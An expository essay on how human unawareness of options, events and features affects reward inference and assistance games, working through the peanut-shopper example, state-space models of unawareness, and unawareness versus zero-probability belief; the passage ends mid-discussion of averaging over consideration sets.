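# Modelling human unawareness of possibilities in preference inference and assistance

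## What is unawareness, and why does it matter for inferring what people want?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do it with purchases. AI developers do it with ratings, corrections and demonstrations, because it is hard to write down everything a system should aim for. Both treat choices as evidence of preference, since someone who picks one thing over another probably prefers it. But people can only pick among things they have thought of, and an observer may not know which things those were.

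Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a shopper buying peanuts at a supermarket. Pack A is expensive and has flashy packaging, while pack B is cheap and plain and holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only A and buys it. A robot that watches her and assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Even if the robot calculates correctly, her purchase supports none of these conclusions, because she didn't notice B.

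### Lack of conception

In ordinary speech, "unaware" often means "not knowing". *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the economic and logical literature, gives the example of a driver who was "aware of the red traffic light", meaning that the driver knew it was red. In the narrower technical sense, being unaware of something means having no conception of it, which is different from lacking information about whether it is true. Someone who is unaware of it holds no belief about it, not even that it has probability zero.

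Schipper compares unawareness with risk and ambiguity, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished, and the peanut example illustrates all three. If the shopper knows that one pack in twenty is stale, she faces risk, because she can list what might happen and assign a probability to each outcome. If she knows that some packs are stale but has no idea how many, she faces ambiguity, because she can list the outcomes but doesn't know their probabilities. If it has never occurred to her that peanuts go stale, she is unaware, because that outcome is missing from her list.

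Having a false belief about an option is also different from being unaware of it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) counts an overconfident agent, one who is mistakenly sure about an event, as perfectly aware of that event. Similarly, a shopper who is wrongly certain that the plain peanuts (B) are stale has still compared the two packs and turned one down. The next section explains how formal models distinguish her from a shopper who never thought of B.

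The original shopper has the concept of a plain pack of peanuts but failed to see one. She still counts as unaware in Schipper's sense, because being aware of something includes having it present in mind and taking it into account. Somebody could make her aware by pointing at the shelf, while other cases need an explanation. The important fact for inference, though, is that she had no opinion of B when she reached for A.

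The Unawareness Project, a research programme at the University of California, Davis, lists major choices that people make without being able to conceive of everything relevant: what to study, whom to marry and which profession to enter. People might well want help with these choices.

### From a choice to a reward function

Reward inference, the standard method for inferring what people want, estimates a reward function from their behaviour. The reward function, written $r$, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When the behaviour is a demonstration of a task, reward inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a given reward to behaviour.

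A single choice is rarely enough to identify the right reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore proposed that the observer keep a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. This distribution is called the prior, $P(r)$, before the observer sees a choice and the posterior afterwards. To compute the posterior, the observer must specify how likely the choice would have been under each candidate.

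The usual answer is the Boltzmann choice rule, on which better options are more likely but not certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. In its simplest form it reads

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, and $C$ is the choice set, the options from which the observer assumes the person was choosing. The function $\exp$ is the exponential. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $c'$ in the choice set, so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks what is best for them: at $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option approaches certainty. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

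$$P(r \mid c, C) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

where $r'$ runs over all the candidate reward functions.

Suppose the robot in the supermarket considers two hypotheses about the shopper. In the first, she likes flashy packs, with $r(A) = 2$ and $r(B) = 1$. In the second, she likes a bargain, with $r(A) = 1$ and $r(B) = 2$. The robot gives each a prior of 50% and assumes $\beta = 2$. If the choice set $C$ contains both packs, a shopper who likes flashy packs buys A with probability 0.88 and a bargain hunter buys it with probability 0.12. After seeing her buy A once, the robot is therefore 88% confident that she likes flashy packs, and after three such purchases it is 99.8% confident. If $C$ contains only A, both kinds of shopper buy A with probability 1, so the same prior and the same purchases leave the robot at 50%, however many times she buys it.

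The inference therefore depends heavily on the set of options $C$, which the observer often cannot see. When a person compares two items side by side, $C$ is explicit. When the person demonstrates a task, Jeon and colleagues take $C$ to be everything the person could have demonstrated, and when somebody switches a robot off, they take the alternative to be doing nothing. They acknowledge that an observer who has to guess $C$ may get it wrong, which makes the inference worse. A later section covers the experiments that measure how much worse.

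The Boltzmann rule also gives the same choice probabilities whether the shopper never saw an option or finds it infinitely bad. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the rule from axioms meant to guide how an artificial agent should choose, not to describe people. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is available, which is compelling for unrelated options but fails for similar ones. The derivation removes an action from the menu by letting its value fall to minus infinity, which is mathematically sound because the exponential of that value shrinks to zero. As a result, an observer who keeps B in the choice set and watches the shopper pass it by every week can keep improving the fit to the data by lowering $r(B)$.

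### Assistance games

We usually infer what people want in order to help them, and the standard model of helping is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$; the robot begins with a prior over it and learns from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal. For years researchers could solve only toy versions, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) then trained an assistant for a house-building game in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible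 goals. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to language-model agents that must decide whether to ask a question or act. On a benchmark of household tasks, its agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

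In all of this the human knows $\theta$ from the start, and the experiments provide it explicitly. When Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people building houses, the builder saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model play the user and gave it the user's true intent in writing. These are sensible ways to test whether an assistant can find out what somebody already has in mind, but they don't include a user who has left something out.

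*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) loosens the assumption by studying a person who is still finding out what they like. One of its models of the learner applies the Boltzmann rule to the person's current estimate of the reward, and this estimate approaches the true reward over time. The learner still has an estimate for every available action from the first step, though the estimates can be badly wrong.

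### Options, events and features

The peanut shopper overlooked something she could have bought. People also overlook things that might happen and ways in which outcomes differ. An observer inferring what they want makes a different kind of mistake in each case.

People can be unaware of some of their options, as in the everyday example of the plain pack. An observer then errs by taking a person's silence about an option as a rejection of it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a theory of how beliefs change as awareness grows, describe larger cases, such as the invention of new financial instruments. Investors were already familiar with gains and losses, but the instruments gave them a new way to reach those outcomes.

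An event is something that affects how an option turns out. A couple books a cheap hotel on a town square, and it never occurs to them that there might be a street festival that night. They considered the hotel carefully. An observer who has the festival calendar, and assumes that they had thought of it too, will conclude that they enjoy noise or do not much value sleep. Karni and Vierø tell a grimmer story of this kind. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Anyone who read the doctors' wishes off their actions, on the assumption that they understood the consequences, would have to suppose that they did not mind infecting their patients. (In Karni and Vierø's own model such a discovery is a new link between an act and a consequence. They treat it as a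 possibility the person had ruled out, and keep "growing awareness" for new acts and new consequences.)

Such misreadings can arise when a method assumes that the person acts on an accurate and complete picture of the task. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning typically makes this assumption. To test how the standard method would interpret inattentive behaviour, the study let it add a bonus for crossing patches of ice to the known reward. The method could then infer that someone liked crossing ice when they had only failed to attend to it.

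A feature is a way in which outcomes differ that a person may care about. Many models build the reward function from features. Jeon and colleagues illustrate theirs with a robot crossing a room, where the reward is a weighted sum for avoiding the rug, staying clean and reaching the goal. Someone looking for a flat might compare rent and size without ever having thought about soundproofing. Given two flats alike in rent and size, they would have no reason to prefer either, even if one was much noisier. An observer who includes soundproofing among the features will therefore give it a weight near zero, and may choose them a noisy flat.

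The same thing can happen when people judge the output of AI systems. Developers commonly train language models on human verdicts about pairs of answers, and interpret the verdicts with the Boltzmann rule for two options. Under this rule, an even split means the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that it can also mean the important difference was hard to see, as when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing's model multiplies the true difference in reward by a number for how much attention the comparison received. When this number is zero, as it is for evaluators who have never thought of the one respect in which two answers differ, the verdicts carry no information about the difference in reward.

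People who become aware of a new feature may not yet have a standard for judging it, a difficulty that mostly does not arise with options and events. Once the shopper sees the plain pack, she can judge it by standards she already has, price and quantity. The flat-hunter may have no standard for sound yet, and it is not obvious that there is a fact about how much they care before they have considered it. Xing defines the target of inference as the "deliberative" reward, the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information. This definition makes the target definite, but it cannot establish that every person has exactly one such evaluation.

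The shopper's case raises three questions. One is how an observer should interpret a choice without knowing which options, events and features the person had in mind. The calculation above shows that the answer can change the probability of a conclusion from 50% to near certainty.

Suppose that next week the shopper notices the plain pack for the first time and buys it. If we assume a fixed choice set, this looks like a change of taste or a mistake, when she may only have learned that the plain pack was there. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover the change in her beliefs either. As Karni and Vierø observe, new information in the Bayesian scheme only shrinks the set of possibilities, and here the set has grown.

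The shopper's purchase of A does not by itself reveal her preferences. She may have seen both packs and liked A's flashy packaging, or she may want a bargain and have seen only A. Even years of the same purchase would fit both accounts, provided that the taste for packaging is strong enough. Xing proves a similar result for paired comparisons, showing that verdicts alone do not in general separate reward from attention and default habits, whatever the statistical method.

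## How does being unaware of something differ from thinking it impossible?

A shopper who is certain that the plain peanuts are stale won't buy them, and neither will a shopper who has never noticed them. Because the two behave alike, economists have often modelled both the same way, giving the overlooked possibility probability zero. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) quotes a referee who called it "folk wisdom" that what is called unawareness is often just a zero-probability belief, but who did not know whether this was right.

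Equating unawareness with thinking something impossible misdescribes what the unaware shopper has in mind. The usual models of knowledge cannot represent an unaware person, and the proof takes four lines. It is harder to say whether anyone could tell the two shoppers apart by their choices, and economists disagree about it.

### Why one state space is not enough

The standard model of knowledge in economics begins with a state space $S$, a set of mutually exclusive ways the world might be. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. The negation $\neg E$ of an event $E$ contains every state in $S$ that is not in $E$. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which a person knows that $E$ has happened, and $U(E)$ is the set of states in which she is unaware of $E$. Both are themselves events, so $K$ and $U$ can be nested. For example, $K(U(E))$ is the event that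 she knows she is unaware of $E$.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked what properties $K$ and $U$ must have for "know" and "unaware" to keep roughly their usual meaning. Their main result needs four conditions.

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she does not know. In symbols, $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$.
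- KU-introspection: nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event. In symbols, $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$, the empty set.
- AU-reflection: someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.
- Necessitation: a person always knows that the true state is somewhere in the state space. In symbols, $K(S) = S$.

Dekel and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted it. Hart did not know that the rules forbade it, and it would be absurd to say he knew that he didn't know. He may well have suspected that he was overlooking something, but he could not have known that it was the driveway rules, because the thought "I may be unaware of some rule about driveways" would have made him aware of the possibility. Necessitation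 looks even safer, because the state space contains every state, so "the true state is in $S$" cannot be false. Knowing it is like knowing that either it will rain or it won't.

Together, however, the four conditions rule out unawareness altogether:

$$\begin{aligned}
U(E) &\subseteq U(U(E)) && \text{(AU-reflection)}\\
&\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) && \text{(plausibility)}\\
&= \neg K(S) && \text{(KU-introspection)}\\
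&= \emptyset && \text{(necessitation)}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that Hart is unaware of the driveway rules. By the first line, he is also unaware that he is unaware of them. Plausibility then implies that he does not know that the statement "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the rules" is true. But by KU-introspection, nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular thing, so that statement is true in every state, and the set of states where it is true is $S$. Hart therefore does not know that the true state is in $S$, which contradicts necessitation. So there is no state in which he is unaware of the rules, or of anything else.

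Economists had hoped to represent unawareness within a single state space by letting people reason imperfectly. Dekel and colleagues test this idea with an example based on a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man breaks in, the dog barks and Watson knows that there is a human intruder. If a dog breaks in, the cat howls and Watson knows that the intruder is a dog. If nobody breaks in, the house is silent, but Watson concludes nothing from the silence and still considers all three cases possible. On the silent night he does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he doesn't know, because he never reflects that the dog would have barked. Suppose we define unawareness as having no knowledge of an event at any level ("he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he doesn't know", and so on). Then on the silent night Watson is unaware of the human intruder and yet aware of being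 unaware of him, which should be impossible without having the intruder in mind.

Dekel and colleagues show that dropping necessitation is not enough, even though somebody with a limited vocabulary may not know truths that lie outside it. If we assume instead that a person who knows $E$ also knows whatever $E$ implies (monotonicity), then anyone who is unaware of one event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues do build a three-state example with neither property, in which a person is unaware of some events and knows others. But in one of its states, that person is aware of an event that is bound to happen and still doesn't know that it has happened. To exclude such cases, they propose assuming that someone who is aware of an event knows the trivial truths about it, such as that it either happens or doesn't (weak necessitation). They then use this and the three conditions on unawareness to prove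 a second theorem, that a person who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Some researchers dispute this verdict. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anybody with genuine unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot be used to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. The point about necessitation is fair. But the second theorem still applies, so a standard model with genuine unawareness must also violate weak necessitation or one of the three conditions on unawareness, and these are hard to give up. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness. They concede that a single state space may be inadequate for one of them, but maintain that it offers a simple way to represent the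 other two. Their objection is therefore partly about what "awareness" means.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to two assumptions in standard models. The first, "real states", is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, a person who knows one also knows the other, and a person who is aware of one is also aware of the other. They think giving up real states is at least as natural as giving up event sufficiency, because the states in a standard model are both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. If Hart has never thought about driveway rules, the rules should be missing from the states he considers possible, rather than true or false in them.

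### A state space for each awareness level

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a model of this kind. Their example is a firm worth 100. A lawsuit would lower its value by 10, and an innovation would raise it by 10. The owner is aware of the possible lawsuit but has never thought of the innovation, and the reverse is true of a potential buyer. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen.

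A single list of states cannot describe this, so Heifetz and colleagues use four, one for each awareness level.

| State space | Its states | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | Four: both, only the lawsuit, only the innovation, neither | The analyst's |
| Innovation only | Two: innovation, no innovation | The buyer's |
| Lawsuit only | Two: lawsuit, no lawsuit | The owner's |
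| Neither | One, in which the firm is simply worth 100 | The owner's and the buyer's views of each other |

The spaces form a lattice, which means that they are ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies and that any two have a smallest space that can express everything either can. They are connected by projections, which take a state in a richer space and erase what the poorer space cannot express. Both "lawsuit and innovation" and "innovation without lawsuit" therefore become "innovation" in the buyer's space.

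An event now spans several spaces. "There is a lawsuit" contains the lawsuit state in the owner's space and the two states in the analyst's space that project to it. Its negation contains the no-lawsuit states in the same two spaces. The states in the buyer's space belong to neither event, because the lawsuit is inexpressible there rather than false. Whatever the true state, the buyer considers only the two states in her own space possible. She is aware of the question of whether there will be an innovation but doesn't know the answer, since she considers both answers possible. She is unaware of the lawsuit because her states cannot express it.

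In this model all four of the conditions hold, and people can still be unaware of things. The escape is in the third line of the proof. KU-introspection still makes $K(U(E))$ empty, but its negation is no longer the set of all states. It contains only the states in spaces rich enough to express $E$, a set that we can call $S_E$. Knowing that the true state is in $S_E$ amounts to being aware of $E$. The chain therefore runs

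$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(S_E) = U(E)$$

and ends where it began. Necessitation remains true of the union of all the spaces, but the argument never gets that far.

Suppose the buyer offers 100 for the firm. She thinks it is worth 100 or 110, so she is glad to buy. The owner thinks it is worth 90 or 100, so he is glad to sell. Each assumes that the other values the firm at exactly 100, so neither finds the other's willingness suspicious. This cannot happen in standard models. If two rational people are never certain of anything false, and it is common knowledge between them that both are willing to trade, they cannot both expect to gain merely because they have different information. The trade alone does not prove unawareness, because deluded people can also trade this way, as Heifetz and colleagues point out. But the buyer in their model believes nothing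 false. She considers the innovation possible, which it is, and has no belief about the lawsuit.

Ten years before the impossibility result, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had found another method that avoids it. Schipper's handbook chapter *Awareness* (2014) applies their method to the same firm. The model keeps one state space with four states and gives each person an awareness set in each state, which lists the sentences that person has in mind there. The buyer's list contains only sentences about the innovation. She explicitly knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible and is also on her list. The model violates event sufficiency because "there is an innovation or there isn't" and "there is a lawsuit or there isn't" are both true in all four states, but the buyer is aware only of the first.

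Halpern and Leandro Rêgo later proved that awareness sets and lattices can describe exactly the same situations when a person's awareness of a sentence depends only on whether she is aware of the basic facts it mentions. Awareness sets are more flexible in other cases. For instance, they could represent somebody who reads search results from the top and gives up halfway, so that what she becomes aware of depends on their order. Schipper objects that awareness sets describe a person only from the outside. In them, she has "implicit" knowledge of things she has never thought of, as if Isaac Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. She also could not use the model herself, because a buyer who looked at it would find the lawsuit there. In a lattice, the buyer's own view is a separate part that she could inspect without learning anything new.

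### Symmetry and the three contracts

The buyer needs the idea of a lawsuit to think that there will be no lawsuit. So she is unaware of the lawsuit exactly when she is unaware of its absence. This property, called symmetry, follows from the definitions in the lattice because an event and its negation belong to the same spaces.

The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one, so they cannot both be zero. A buyer who gives a lawsuit probability zero is therefore certain that there will be no lawsuit, whereas a buyer who has never thought of lawsuits has no opinion on either possibility.

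Some theorists do not assume symmetry. Dekel and colleagues did not need it for their theorem and doubted that it was essential to unawareness. In David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's model of framing, a person can overlook an event completely without overlooking its negation. Christian Ewerhart proposed a standard model in which anyone who is unaware of an event believes that it will not happen, which comes close to the folk wisdom. Heifetz and colleagues accept that this may suit some kinds of unawareness, but note that it conflicts with the other formal approaches. Symmetry is hard to deny, however, when a person has no conception of an event.

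Schipper uses symmetry to design a test based on choices. The test relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's idea of a null event. An event is null for a person if changing what she would receive in that event never changes her choices. In standard theory, these are the events to which she gives probability zero. In Schipper's example, someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and the seller can offer three contracts that differ in only one clause. Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, while contract 2 makes the seller responsible. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens.

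| | Buyer's payoff with a lawsuit | Buyer's payoff without one | Payoff as an unaware buyer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose the buyer is aware of the lawsuit, gives it probability $p$ and cares only about the average payoff. To her, contract 1 is worth $100 - 20p$, contract 2 is worth 100, and contract 3 is worth $80 + 20p$. If she thinks a lawsuit is impossible, the values are 100, 100 and 80, so she is indifferent between the first two contracts and avoids the third. If she thinks it is certain, she avoids the first. At $p = 10\%$ the values are 98, 100 and 82. For any $p$, the shortfalls of contracts 1 and 3 relative to contract 2 add up to 20, so no probability makes her indifferent among all three. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits is indifferent among them, because each looks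 to her like a firm worth 100.

Schipper proves in general that someone who gives an event probability zero treats the event as null but not its negation, whereas someone unaware of the event treats both as null. Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011) extends this result from outside events, such as lawsuits, to events that include what the person herself knows.

The proof assumes that the buyer maximises expected utility at her level of awareness, and that events outside her awareness do not affect how she ranks the contracts. Schipper acknowledges that it would be better to test these assumptions together with her awareness. The test also depends on aware buyers reading the contracts. A buyer who is aware of lawsuits but signs without reading will also be indifferent among the three contracts, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she is unaware of lawsuits.

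### Asking without telling

Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, had already raised a more basic objection to any test of this kind. An observer has to offer someone bets on a lawsuit to find out how she ranks them, and the offer makes her aware of the lawsuit. Symmetry may therefore describe her state of mind correctly but have almost no observable consequences.

Li adds that an unaware person can sometimes make the same bets as someone who thinks the event impossible. For example, Alex is about to draw a ball from an urn of red, black and white balls, but he is unaware of the red ones. He can't bet that the ball is "not red", but he can make an equivalent bet that it is "black or white", and he will take it as eagerly as if he had considered red and ruled it out.

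Schipper answers that a person can be offered an option without being made aware of everything it contains. A buyer chooses a label, such as "buy the firm on these terms", and how she understands it depends on what she is aware of. If the clause about the lawsuit is in the middle of a long legal document, the seller can change it from one contract to the next without making her think of a lawsuit, and the observer can see whether the change affects her choice.

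As Schipper admits, this works only while the buyer has not read the fine print. Suppose she prefers offer $f$ to offer $g$, and $g$ to a new offer $h$. While studying $h$, she finds a clause that makes her aware of lawsuits, and she then chooses $h$ over $f$. Her choices now form a cycle. If the observer offers her $f$ and $g$ again, she picks $g$, and her choices are consistent from then on. A cycle that occurs once and then disappears is a sign that she used to be unaware of something, but the observer cannot tell what it was. The observer also cannot repeat the experiment on the same buyer, because there is no reliable way to make her unaware again.

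Schipper's reply therefore works for contracts, insurance policies and other options with details that people tend to skip, but it doesn't help with a plain bet on a lawsuit, where the event is part of the offer. In such cases, Li instead looks for evidence in how people bet on things they were aware of all along.

### Pure and partial unawareness

Li imagines a person who ranks bets twice, once while unaware of something and again after hearing about it. Bob, for example, knows that it may or may not rain, but it has never occurred to him that there could be an earthquake. He considers a bet that pays him $10 if it rains and costs him $10 if it doesn't. We can interpret the bet he has in mind in two ways.

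Bob may take the bet to mean that he gets $10 whenever it rains, whatever else happens. Li calls this pure unawareness. When Bob hears about earthquakes, each of his states splits in two, so "rain" becomes "rain with an earthquake" and "rain without one". The probabilities he gives to these two add up to the probability he used to give to rain. He ranks his old bets as he did before, and the only change is that he can now also bet on earthquakes. He never behaved as if earthquakes were impossible, so his earlier behaviour offers nothing to compare with a zero-probability belief.

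Alternatively, Bob may be taking it for granted that the ground will stay still, without being aware that he is assuming anything about earthquakes. Li calls this partial unawareness. Bob's old states then correspond only to the states without an earthquake. This is the case that looks like thinking an earthquake impossible.

Alex's unawareness of the red balls has to be partial, because a ball has only one colour. If he sees only black and white, he is assuming that no ball is red. How this affects his beliefs depends on why he overlooked the red balls. If he is colour-blind and mistakes red for black, his bet on black was really a bet on black or red, and he will have thought black more likely than it is. If he mistakes red for white, he will have overestimated white instead.

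Without knowing the reason, Li can still set limits. She assumes that Alex's old valuation of a bet lies between two valuations that he would give once he knows about the red balls: one for the bet with the better prize on red, and one for the bet with the worse prize on red. Let $\mu_1$ be his beliefs while he was unaware and $\mu_2$ his beliefs afterwards. It follows that

$$\mu_1(E) \ge \mu_2(E)$$

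for every event $E$ that he was aware of from the start. Becoming aware can lower the probabilities of the old possibilities but never raise them. If Alex ends up giving each colour a probability of 1/3, then he must have given black at least 1/3 before, and white at least 1/3 too. Since the two added up to one, each was somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Li considers this a weak restriction, and it is, because it says nothing about how the probabilities of black and white compare with each other.

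That freedom makes reversals of choice possible. Suppose an urn has equal numbers of red, black and white balls, and Alex sees the red ones as black. He thinks black has a probability of 2/3 and white 1/3. He can choose a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is black or one that pays $15 if it is white. He chooses black, because he expects that bet to pay $6.67 on average and the other $5. Then somebody tells him about the red balls. He now gives black and white a probability of 1/3 each, which makes the bets worth $3.33 and $5, so he switches to white. He still wants as much money as possible. Both bets pay nothing if the ball is red, so the prizes for red cannot explain the switch.

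Now imagine that Alex had known about red balls all along but had given them probability zero, with the same 2/3 for black and 1/3 for white. He then learns that red has a probability of 1/3 after all. Under the standard extension of Bayes' rule to such cases, which Li takes from the economist Roger Myerson, news about red should not affect how he compares bets that pay the same on red. Black must therefore remain twice as likely as white. The new probabilities are 4/9 for black and 2/9 for white, the bets are worth $4.44 and $3.33, and he stays with black. (Keeping the ratio fixed is also what reverse Bayesianism prescribes for people whose awareness grows, a rule that a later section examines.)

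A defender of zero probability can reply that Alex learns different things in the two stories. In the first, he learned that some of the balls he had taken for black were red, and any Bayesian who learned this would also think black less likely. Li's view is that becoming aware of a possibility typically brings such lessons, by exposing connections between it and the old possibilities that Alex could not have seen before. This seems right about Alex, but it weakens the reversal as evidence against a zero-probability belief. An observer who sees him switch can rule out such a belief only if what he heard was irrelevant to black and white. If he doesn't switch, the observer can rule out neither unawareness nor a zero-probability belief, because Li's bound also allows every pattern that a zero-probability belief would produce.

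Li thinks that such reversals also differ in kind from the familiar ones caused by temptation. People who expect to give in to temptation tomorrow may want to limit their own choices today. People who suspect that there are things they haven't thought of would instead like to keep their options open, because they expect to know better tomorrow, though they can't say in what way.

All of these comparisons use bets for money, so that Bob and Alex understand the prizes even when they do not understand what might happen. Li admits that real choices are often less clear. If Bob plans a holiday in California without thinking of earthquakes, he has also not thought of what an earthquake would do to the holiday. People can also be unaware of some of their options. Suppose Charlie is deciding whether to go for a walk in the park, and it has never occurred to him that it might rain. He doesn't think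 of taking an umbrella, though that might be his favourite plan if he thought of rain. Someone who had thought of rain and dismissed it as impossible would have the umbrella among his options, but would leave it at home as a nuisance. Li regards this incomplete set of options as the most striking feature of unawareness, and thinks standard decision theory is poorly suited to it because the theory takes the options as given.

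### How well probability zero can imitate unawareness

There is still a good case that the difference is slight. Li observed in 2008 that the results of every existing model of unawareness could also be obtained with zero-probability beliefs. She also gave a method for turning any case of growing awareness into a model that uses such beliefs.

The construction combines the person's old and new states in one list, a disjoint union, which keeps them separate even where they seem to describe the same thing. Alex's list has five states: black and white as he used to understand them, and black, white and red as he understands them now. At first he gives the three new states a combined probability of zero. The construction treats learning about red balls as surprising news that the true state is one of these three, and he moves all his belief to them. Because his old and new beliefs concern different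 states, the construction can fit any behaviour before the discovery together with any behaviour after it.

The drawback is that this model predicts nothing, because it can fit any change in belief. It would allow Alex to go from thinking black and white equally likely to being 99% sure of white, which Li's bound forbids. An analyst could add the bound, or some other link between the old states and the new ones, but to choose the link she would have to work out how unawareness affects beliefs. Li says that this defeats the purpose of using zero probability.

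Schipper offers a similar construction for a person whose awareness does not change, which "flattens" the lattice by putting the states of all its spaces into one large state space. For the three contracts this gives three states: lawsuit, no lawsuit, and a blank state in which the question does not arise. The model gives the unaware buyer a probability of one on the blank state, so lawsuit and no lawsuit can both have probability zero. All three contracts pay 100 in the blank state, so the model correctly predicts that she is indifferent among them. Schipper calls this "impersonal" expected utility and proves that it fits exactly the same choices as the theory with separate awareness levels, so choices cannot be used to decide between the two.

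The impersonal version has two drawbacks for the analyst. One is that probability zero becomes ambiguous, since the lawsuit has probability zero both for a buyer who has ruled it out and for a buyer who has never thought of it. To tell these buyers apart, the analyst must check whether "no lawsuit" also has probability zero, and must remember that "no lawsuit" excludes the blank state, even though the blank state contains no lawsuit. The analyst therefore still needs the lattice's special definition of negation.

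The other loss is that the probabilities are now only the analyst's, not the buyer's. Economists often say that people behave "as if" they were weighing probabilities, without claiming that anyone does the sums. Ordinarily a person could at least do them. The unaware buyer could not, because to say "I give the lawsuit probability zero because I am unaware of it" she would have to think about the lawsuit. The analyst can still use the zero to predict which contract she will sign, but it would be a mistake to read it as her opinion of the lawsuit, since she has never formed one.

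## What does an observer get wrong when a person overlooked an option?

An observer who mistakes an overlooked option for a rejected one may be slightly wrong about a person's tastes or believe the opposite of the truth. The peanut example is small enough to work through by hand.

As before, the robot starts with equal probabilities that the shopper likes flashy packs or thrift, and $\beta$ is 2. Let the pack she prefers be worth 1 to her and the other 0. The Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in reward, so a shopper who saw both packs still buys the one she prefers with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$ and the other with probability 0.12. When she buys A, the robot's probability that she likes flashy packs rises to 88% if it assumes she saw both, and stays at 50% if it assumes she saw only A.

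A more careful robot admits that it doesn't know what she saw. If it gives an even chance to her having noticed B, the probability that she buys A becomes, for each taste, an average of the two cases:

$$P(A \mid \text{flashy}) = \tfrac12(0.88) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.94, \qquad P(A \mid \text{thrift}) = \tfrac12(0.12) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.56$$

The probability that she likes flashy packs is now $0.94/(0.94+0.56) = 0.63$.

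The purchase is also evidence about what she noticed. A shopper who saw both packs buys A half the time, averaging over the two tastes, while one who saw only A always buys it. So her buying A lowers the probability that she noticed B from 1/2 to 1/3. If the robot later learns that she is thrifty, it should be 89% sure that she missed B.

### Averaging over what she might have noticed

The same calculation works for any number of options. Let $S$ be a possible consideration set, meaning the options the person in fact took into account. Then

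$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(r) \sum_{S \ni c} P(S \mid r)\, P(c \mid r, S)}{\sum_{r'} P(r') \sum_{S \ni c} P(S \mid r')\, P(c \mid r', S)}$$

The inner sums run over every set that contains the chosen option $c$, since she can't have chosen something she never considered. $P(S \mid r)$ is the probability that somebody with reward function $r$ considers exactly the options in $S$, and $P(c \mid r, S)$ is the Boltzmann rule with $S$ as the choice set. An observer who puts all the probability on one set recovers the standard formula.

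Economists have long used models of this kind. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Charles Manski with a 1977 model in which people draw their choice sets from an unknown distribution. In *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria list "integrating over" the sets as one of the two most popular approaches.

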